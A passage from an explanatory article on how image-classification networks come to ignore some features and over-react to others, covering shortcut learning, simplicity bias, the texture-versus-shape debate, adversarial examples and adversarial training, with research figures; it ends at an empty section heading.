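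Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training. It rewards a network for using enough evidence to get the label right, but not for using further evidence that points to the same label. In one of their test problems, a network has to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. The squares of the point's coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 100 on the outer one. A classifier that added up only 40 of the squares would typically get about 0.4 for an inner point and 40 for an outer one, so it would almost never be wrong. But it would ignore the other 60 coordinates, so someone could stretch those until an inner point reached the outer sphere, and the classifier would still label it "inner". The network they trained scored 100% on this problem, yet they found ways to move points from one sphere to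 the other without changing its answer.

They also added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the digit. Networks trained on these images made no errors on them. When the researchers removed the pixel, a standard network misread 74% of the digits and the invertible one misread 57%, even though the digits hadn't changed. A modified error measure, which penalises the invertible network if a second classifier can work out the label from the unused entries, reduced its errors to 35%.

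### The cost of resisting small changes

Tramèr and colleagues trace the trade-off between over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity to the way defences measure the distance between two images. The usual measures compare pixel values and match human judgement poorly. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total distance as adding barely visible noise.

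Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label. If the distance measure doesn't match human judgement, some image will have harmless changes larger than ε*. A network that resists changes only up to ε* may still mislabel an image after a larger, harmless change. If it resists larger changes, it must keep the old label for some image that has changed enough to need a new one. No limit avoids both errors. A better distance measure would avoid both, but building a perfect one is provably as hard as solving the original recognition task.

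They tested the argument on handwritten digits, where defences against small changes work best. They altered digits within a fixed limit, partly by program and partly by hand, and asked 40 people what the altered images showed. One defended network came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images, for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is generous, since changes of 0.5 could turn every image into the same flat grey. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made the original label wrong. On 100 images altered by program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 altered by hand, it agreed on 12%.

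An undefended network did better on images that people agreed had become a different digit after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the new digit 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks, though some of the changes went beyond what those defences were designed for. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy on normal test images because the dataset is so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the number of bright pixels, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, predicts it fairly well in this dataset. Rotating and shifting the training images made defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

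The evidence for photographs is thinner because no one had yet managed to make networks resist large changes to them. The argument still applies to small objects, which take up few pixels and so contribute little to the total distance. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Tausani and colleagues studied was trained to resist changes of up to 3, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all changes. Adding a 12-pixel object that differs from its background by half the brightness range in each colour is a change of exactly 3. A network that fully resisted such changes would respond the same way whether or not the object was there. A distant pedestrian can be that small, and a higher limit would cover bigger objects.

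In Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, two images had similar encodings only if they also looked similar, which suggests less excessive invariance. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Tramèr and colleagues, who studied final labels under limited changes, while Engstrom and colleagues studied internal encodings and allowed any change. A network can encode a difference better and still be less likely to change its label in response. The improvement in encoding may also be limited to some layers, since Tausani and colleagues found that it weakened when they varied images in the deeper ones.

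### From selectivity to blindness

The mathematics supports the conclusion that a system tuned to some features must be blind to others, but not that those others matter.

Any system that recognises things gives the same answer to different inputs. Two photographs of one dog from different angles differ in almost every pixel, and labelling both "dog" means ignoring those differences. But the steps before the answer can still preserve them. The invertible network kept every detail until the final step and recognised objects about as well as competing networks. Ignoring additional differences can also help. Liu and colleagues found noise that barely affected a vision transformer's output and trained the model further with that noise, so that it ignored even more. The model became more resistant to both deliberate attacks and natural image degradation.

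Whether an ignored difference matters depends on the task. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) states that a null space "works like a blind spot to a matrix", which is true only in a loose sense. The two three-pixel filters are well suited to reading print in changing light and useless for telling whether a lamp is on, with the same weights and the same null space. Jacobsen and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing the system's answer f with the correct answer o. Ignoring the difference between x and x′ is an error only if

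f(x) = f(x′) while o(x) ≠ o(x′).

Counting ignored dimensions can't settle this, because the count is the same whether they contain faint speckle or whole digits.

The ignored difference also has to occur in use to matter. The images that look like terriers but that the network classifies as geese were made using the network's gradients, and they depend on precise pixel values at the edge of a level set. They show that the network can make the error, but not that it often will. The missing pixel in the digit experiment is more worrying in practice, because nobody had to search for a special image and the failure covered an easily described class, digits without the pixel.

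Even then, another part of the system may register what the filters ignore. A third filter, (1, 1, 1), gives 37 for the darker three-pixel image and 337 for the brighter one. Frogs locate stationary barriers without the part of the brain that directs them to prey. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring how much of an input falls into a network's null space, the part the network discards, and flagging inputs with an unusually large amount. Such additions work only if they have access to the pixels or to an encoding that keeps the difference, so decision rules that share one encoder all miss any difference it has lost.

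## How training decides which features a network uses

Which features a network ignores depends largely on which ones lowered its error during training. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from elephants using 1,000 photographs, half of each. A classifier that uses only texture (fur or wrinkled skin) gets 98% of them right. One that uses only shape gets 90%, because some animals are partly hidden or facing away. Training therefore favors texture. If every animal is then given a random texture, so that half the elephants have fur, the texture classifier falls to 50%, which is chance, while the shape classifier still gets 90%.

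A network could also use both features. The odds are 49 to 1 for the label that texture indicates and 9 to 1 for the label that shape indicates. If their errors are independent, the odds still favour texture by more than 5 to 1 when the two disagree, so the best classifier always follows texture. The table also gives each classifier's cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

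| Features used | Accuracy in training | Cross-entropy | Accuracy with random texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| Texture | 98% | 0.098 | 50% |
| Both | 98% | 0.064 | 50% |

Learning shape first would cut the error by 0.368. Once the network has learned texture, adding shape cuts it by only 0.034, less than a tenth as much. If texture always gave the right label, adding shape wouldn't reduce the error at all. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out this weakness of cross-entropy.

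### Shortcut features

Texture in this example is a shortcut feature, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates another with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures therefore did not favour shape, the rule the researchers intended, over the other two.

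Shortcuts in real data can be harder to spot. The same review describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. Other shortcuts are fine patterns that people can barely see.

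A shortcut differs from a label error because a network can learn it even when every label is correct. For example, a network may use grass to recognise cows in pictures that are correctly labelled. When Plumb and colleagues mislabelled pictures with both a square and a circle, the networks learned from the wrong labels, and correct labels would have removed the blind spot.

Learning a shortcut is a different problem from having too little data. A network trained on too few examples tends to do badly on new images from the same source, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut does well on them. If texture agrees with the label in 98% of photographs, training on ten million of them rewards the use of texture just as much as training on 1,000. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even large, varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would help, because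 grass doesn't predict the label in those images.

### Simplicity bias

In the cat and elephant example, the shortcut was also the more predictive feature, but networks sometimes pick the less predictive one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. For their simplest feature, a single threshold separates the classes. For a "7-slab" feature, the classes alternate in seven bands along a line, so separating them takes six thresholds.

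In one dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the many 7-slab features could predict all of them. Networks trained on this data scored about 95%, and scrambling all the 7-slab features did not change their scores. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the 7-slab features and scored 100%, which shows that they had the capacity to learn the more accurate solution.

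Researchers made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, using 0 for every car and 1 for every truck. ResNet-50 and three other networks scored 100% by using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their outputs, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. Adversarial training and averaging several networks did not make them use the photographs.

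Composite images that place a digit above a truck are unlike ordinary photographs, so results from them may not carry over. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers used such composites because "feature" has no rigorous general definition, and composites make the separate features easy to identify. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their result applies more widely. Some support comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), which distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. It reports that availability can outweigh predictiveness, and that with naturalistic images, common networks rely on incidental features more than is statistically justified. However, the two factors are hard to separate, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026)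 found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose.

Simplicity bias can do harm even without a shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can make a network perform worse on a group of images just because the network finds that group more complex, even if the dataset contains equal numbers from each group. Checking for misleading correlations would not reveal a blind spot that arose this way.

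### Ignored or never learned

A network that relies on a shortcut may still encode the better feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues this in response to the simplicity-bias results. The study retrained only the last layer of networks that seemed to depend heavily on backgrounds, using a small set of images in which the background did not predict the object. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of robustness to misleading correlations. A last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers supply, so those layers must have encoded the objects, and the failure in such cases lies in how the last layer weights the features.

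Retraining the last layer may recover only part of the lost accuracy. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this on images that combined digits and photographs, in which the misleading feature predicted the label perfectly. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, about halfway to a baseline network's 87.75%. The middle layers may have discarded the information needed to close the remaining gap. The network could still tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, so it had mostly lost finer distinctions.

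*Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes from theory that ordinary training learns the intended feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one. In the cat and elephant example, shape is the noisier feature, so the theory suggests that retraining the last layer would fail because the network would have learned little about shape.

Other replies defend the bias itself. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a program to search for new activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's layers that help produce the bias. For image classification, the best functions were almost identical to existing ones, which suggests that the usual degree of simplicity bias is close to ideal there. For problems with shortcuts, functions that favoured more complex rules did better. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look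 at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match images to text. More simplicity bias was associated with better accuracy on images unlike the training data but worse resistance to direct adversarial attacks. Reducing the bias everywhere would therefore be a poor solution.

### When more data changes the feature

More data of the same kind can remove a shortcut if the better feature is also the more predictive one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length for a rule is

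L + N·c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and c is the average number of bits still needed to specify each label once the rule is known. Suppose a colour rule takes 200 bits plus 0.5 per image, and a shape rule takes 5,000 bits plus 0.1 per image. Colour gives the shorter description up to 12,000 images, and shape does after that.

The researchers tested the theory on coloured digits that networks had to sort into low and high. With more data, networks switched from colour, which was easy to learn but less reliable, to the shape of the digit. In a second set-up, each image also had a small watermark that predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. Networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Across all the variants,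 the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive for so simple a formula, but coloured digits are far less complex than street scenes, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features.

For the cats and elephants, the formula implies that the rule using both features beats texture alone when there is enough data, because it has lower cross-entropy. But that rule still follows texture whenever the two features disagree.

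### The cue-conflict experiment

Shah's composites did not show which features networks use in ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had already given an influential answer for convolutional networks (CNNs). They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. The researchers then calculated how often answers matched the shape, excluding those that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

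People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training task helps explain which features the networks use, because a network can evidently score well on it using mostly local detail. A modified ResNet-50 whose units each received input from only a 9×9-pixel patch, too small to contain the outline of most animals, still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the full network.

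To change the network's preference for texture, the researchers repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time in the cue-conflict test. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images, since the same architecture could learn to prefer shape.

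### The dispute over texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the experiment. The "texture" in the images included colours and parts of outlines. It also covered the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

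Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, and removed colour. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the unaltered ones.

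| | 3×3 tiles | 6×6 tiles | Smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the image tiles were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that recognised objects purely by texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The researchers conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape.

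The result is hard to reconcile with the view that the network uses only texture, but it doesn't show that texture matters less than shape. By the team's measures, shuffling a 6×6 grid of tiles left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A stronger smoothing filter might have reduced the network's performance much more. Shuffling also adds false edges and breaks up any pattern wider than a tile (about 37 pixels).

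Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One complaint is that the shape score depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Another is that the 2018 test considered only its own 16 categories. When the team allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

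Their replacement test isolates shape and texture as far as possible, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each image scores 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all of the network's guesses, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25. The scores are averaged separately for the shape and texture classes, and texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. A standard ResNet-50 that scored 0.77 for texture on the cue-conflict images scored 0.49 on the new test, where 0.5 means no preference.

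Kim and colleagues validate the new test partly by checking that training methods have the effects they expected, so it is less persuasive as evidence for those effects. The test also measures how well a network recognises shape and texture separately, whereas the 2018 experiment measured which one the network follows when they conflict. A network can be equally good at both and still follow texture in a conflict, as the best classifier of cats and elephants does. The 2018 figures still describe what networks did with those images, but they don't support the broader claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape.

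### What changes the learned features

The training data have the clearest effect. Repainting the training images raised the share of ResNet-50's choices that matched shape from 22% to 81%. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch, with the same basic procedure, on images from different fields. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Texture is a legitimate cue for telling fields from housing estates, so the same feature can be a shortcut in one task and the intended feature in another.

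Augmentation, which means randomly altering training images by cropping, blurring or mixing them, also affects which features a network uses. The modern recipe for ResNet-50 raised the accuracy that remained after 6×6 shuffling from 28% to 62%, but it also included longer training and other changes, so the increase can't be attributed to augmentation alone. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that four families of training methods, including mixing images and distorting their texture, produced significant shifts towards shape. Adversarial training produced no significant shift on their test but a large one towards shape on the cue-conflict images, so the measured effect of a method can depend on the test.

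Some newer methods change what the network learns from. *The Shape of Events* (2026) used distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another, to pass on features learned from event cameras, which mostly register moving edges. In the cue-conflict test, the resulting models classified images by shape much more often, approaching the human rate. They also lost more accuracy than the baseline when tiles were shuffled. The paper describes this as a shift of preference and does not claim that the models rely less on texture. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, constrained training directly and got networks to encode much more of the photograph in Shah's digit-and-photograph images. However, in a broader test on unfamiliar data, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups of ordinary ones.

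Language supervision has a less certain effect. Captions may help a network learn to prefer shape, but it can also learn this without them. In the shuffling test, CLIP came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy, while ViT, an ordinary vision transformer of the same size, kept 64%. But DeiT, also the same size and trained without captions, kept 73%. CLIP also learned from different images, so captions may not explain its higher score. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in both an open version of CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

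The evidence that scale affects which features a network uses is weaker still, because larger models usually differ in their data and training too. In the shuffling test, size alone predicts poorly how much accuracy a model keeps. EfficientNet, with 30 million weights, kept 24% of its accuracy, while the modern ResNet-50, with 26 million, kept 62%. ViT, with 87 million, kept about the same share as the ResNet-50. In Shah's experiments, even a network with a hidden layer of 2,000 units used the one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones that were just as predictive.

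## Adversarial examples and features people do not use

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that, unlike textures and outlines, are too faint for a person to notice. A network that relies on these faint patterns becomes over-sensitive to changes that nobody can see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They moved each pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, then gave the photograph a different label.

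### How small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, and they started from a single filter. If someone adds a small change η to an image x, the filter's score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The score rises most if we add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, because then every term of w·η is positive. The increase is

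ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If ε is 0.01, each pixel changes by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. In a linear model with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, each change shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they raise it by 1.0 if every change matches the sign of its weight. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. With a million weights, the aligned shift would be 100 and the random one about 0.1, so the gap widens as images get larger.

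Whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on the scale of the scores. If the score is the log odds that a picture shows a dog, a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the classifier's confidence in "dog" from 62% to 38%, while the random change leaves it at 62%.

For a deep network, the gradient of the error takes the place of the weights, since it gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to alter handwritten digits, changing pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network that sorted all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. Training similar networks on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, as they got 86% to 90% of the altered digits wrong. Random noise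 almost never resembles a change aligned with the gradient, so training on it does little to make a network resistant to such changes.

The linear explanation is less well supported for deep networks than for single filters. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks' outputs change along straight lines from an image and found significantly more nonlinearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is nearly linear around each image. The attack still worked, which suggests that exact linearity isn't needed as long as the small contributions mostly shift the output in the same direction.

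The account also leaves out where the weights come from. The weights that separated 3s from 7s classified ordinary digits almost perfectly, yet they formed a pattern that people would not recognise as related to either digit.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such patterns are real regularities in the data. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they sort features as follows:

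- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each image. In symbols, the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ), taken over all allowed changes δ, is at least some positive number γ.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the worst allowed changes can reverse its correlation with the label.

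Suppose the 10,000-weight filter gives a feature for which y·f(x) averages 0.6. The absolute values of its weights add up to 100, so changes of 0.01 per pixel can lower the average by 1.0, to −0.4, and the feature is non-robust. Another feature also averages 0.6, but the absolute values of its weights add up to only 10. The same changes can lower its average only to 0.5, so it is robust.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between these two features, because they predict the label equally well on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability follows from training networks only to be accurate. On this view, a tail or an ear is no more natural a cue for a network than an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

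Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that differs from it only on images that never occur. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that mixing a robust feature with a fragile, useless one can also produce a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation.

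### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and ships. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded like this:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they shifted every class by one place in the list, so that all cats became "deer", for instance.
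3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network put it in the new class.
4. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, it still looked like a cat, and the label "deer" looked like a mistake.
5. They trained a fresh network on these photographs only and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with correct labels.

They repeated the procedure on a subset of ImageNet.

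| Training images and labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With shifted labels, a network that learned from what people see would score even lower, because it would learn to call cats "deer" and so mislabel almost every ordinary photograph. The score of 43.7% must come largely from the faint alterations. These contained patterns that also occur in real deer photographs, so a network that had never seen a correctly labelled deer could still recognise some deer.

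The random-label result is weaker evidence. Pushing a photograph towards "deer" also moves its visible features very slightly towards those of deer, and because the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from that slight correlation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label set, so some of the accuracy there comes from robust features. On the shifted-label set, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance.

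Repetitions have confirmed the experiment's result, though with lower scores. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a limit on the total change to each photograph, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to 27.3%. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, it gave the correct label to 23.7% and the shifted one to 40.4%, so it followed the visible content more often than the hidden pattern. Networks can learn from non-robust features in both cases, but whether they rely on them more than on visible ones depends on how the researcher alters the images.

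Non-robust features also help explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Features or bugs

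Nakkiran then built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He looked for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on them with shifted labels classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it learned nothing about the real classes from the alterations.

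Such failures are bugs in the sense that they come from one particular set of trained weights. Nakkiran also produced them in a task with no fragile features, telling almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones. A linear classifier could resist changes of 0.9 per pixel. But after he mislabelled a tenth of the training images, a network trained until it fitted nearly all of the training set changed its answer when pixels shifted by 0.01. The network was robust early in training, before its decision boundary bent around the mislabelled images.

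Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Both replies are fair, though the original paper's title is easily read as claiming that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

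Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They made adversarial examples for one network and checked how much they changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, 64% of successful examples had little effect on the other networks, so most were probably bugs. At 8/255, the figure was 0.2%. As the limit rises, attacks thus shift from mainly exploiting quirks of one network to mainly exploiting features that similar networks share. The bugs were also easier to undo, as the mild random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training restored the correct label in about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer, but in fewer than 5% of ordinary ones.

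Another objection is that a feature should do more than predict labels to count as real. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained encoders on CIFAR-10 images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained with labels and with three methods that need none, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Then they fitted a linear classifier to each encoder and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original photographs. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

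Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the original claim but does not refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label, and non-robust features do that on photographs the network has never seen. Li and colleagues also found that encoders trained without labels have non-robust features, which are just as hard to transfer.

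They also questioned a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on images made to contain mainly the features of a robust network seemed to produce a robust network. Most of that robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this with their own version of the experiment. With attacks limited to 3/255, their network still classified 42.2% of test images correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network, but at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%. Li and colleagues had suggested that robust features alone may not be enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the network had learned fragile features again, because visible features contain fragile parts that also predict the label.

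*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly proposed that many non-robust features respond to small, distinctive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the phrase "features people do not use" is partly wrong, because people do use whiskers to recognise cats. They just don't stop seeing a cat when the whiskers are a few shades lighter.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose that superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, may be a major cause. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In a full-sized image network, they report only the second effect, so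 whether superposition causes adversarial examples there remains open.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent directions, whereas the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class varied in about 3,060. A region that spreads in nearly every direction lies close to almost any starting image, so a small change is often enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions spread in fewer directions were more robust. The researchers found these images by adjusting random noise until the network classified it confidently, so the high figure partly reflects how little adjustment the noise needed. The work describes the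 failure well but doesn't explain why training produces such regions.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training procedure. In each round, the program:

1. takes a batch of correctly labelled images;
2. searches, for each image, for the change within a fixed limit that raises the network's error most;
3. adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered images, keeping the correct labels;
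4. moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the changed weights have new weaknesses.

In symbols, the program looks for weights that minimise the average over all images of

max L(x + δ, y), taken over |δ| ≤ ε,

where L is the error and the limit applies to every pixel. Non-robust features lose their value under this rule, because the search reverses their correlation with the label. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved a version of this for a small network and simplified data. Ordinary training mainly learned the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthened the robust ones and suppressed the others.

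Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that mixed ordinary and altered digits equally. It cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits. However, when the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 94.1% of ordinary test photographs after normal training and 87.8% after adversarial training. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly whatever change someone makes within a set limit, rose from 0.7% to 61.6% at a limit of 8/255.

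Adversarial training also takes more computation. A ten-step search adds ten gradient calculations to every update of the weights, for about eleven times the work of ordinary training. A single-step search takes much less computation, but training with it can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained with a single-step search that had a robust accuracy of zero, a failure that could not be detected from its 84.89% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

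The protection is also narrow. When Crawford and colleagues doubled the limit to 16/255, the robust accuracy of their trained network fell from 61.6% to 14.2%. A limit on pixel values also leaves out other changes that preserve what a picture shows, such as small rotations and shifts of hue. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A network that resists larger changes may also ignore changes that turn a picture into something else, as Tramèr and colleagues found with digits.

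Sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes less computation than adversarial training, searches for harmful changes to the weights instead of the image. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% but did not help at 5/255. Although it removed many bugs, manipulating the network's features took the same size of change as in an ordinary network. After adversarial training, it took a change about four times as large.

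### How robust current models are

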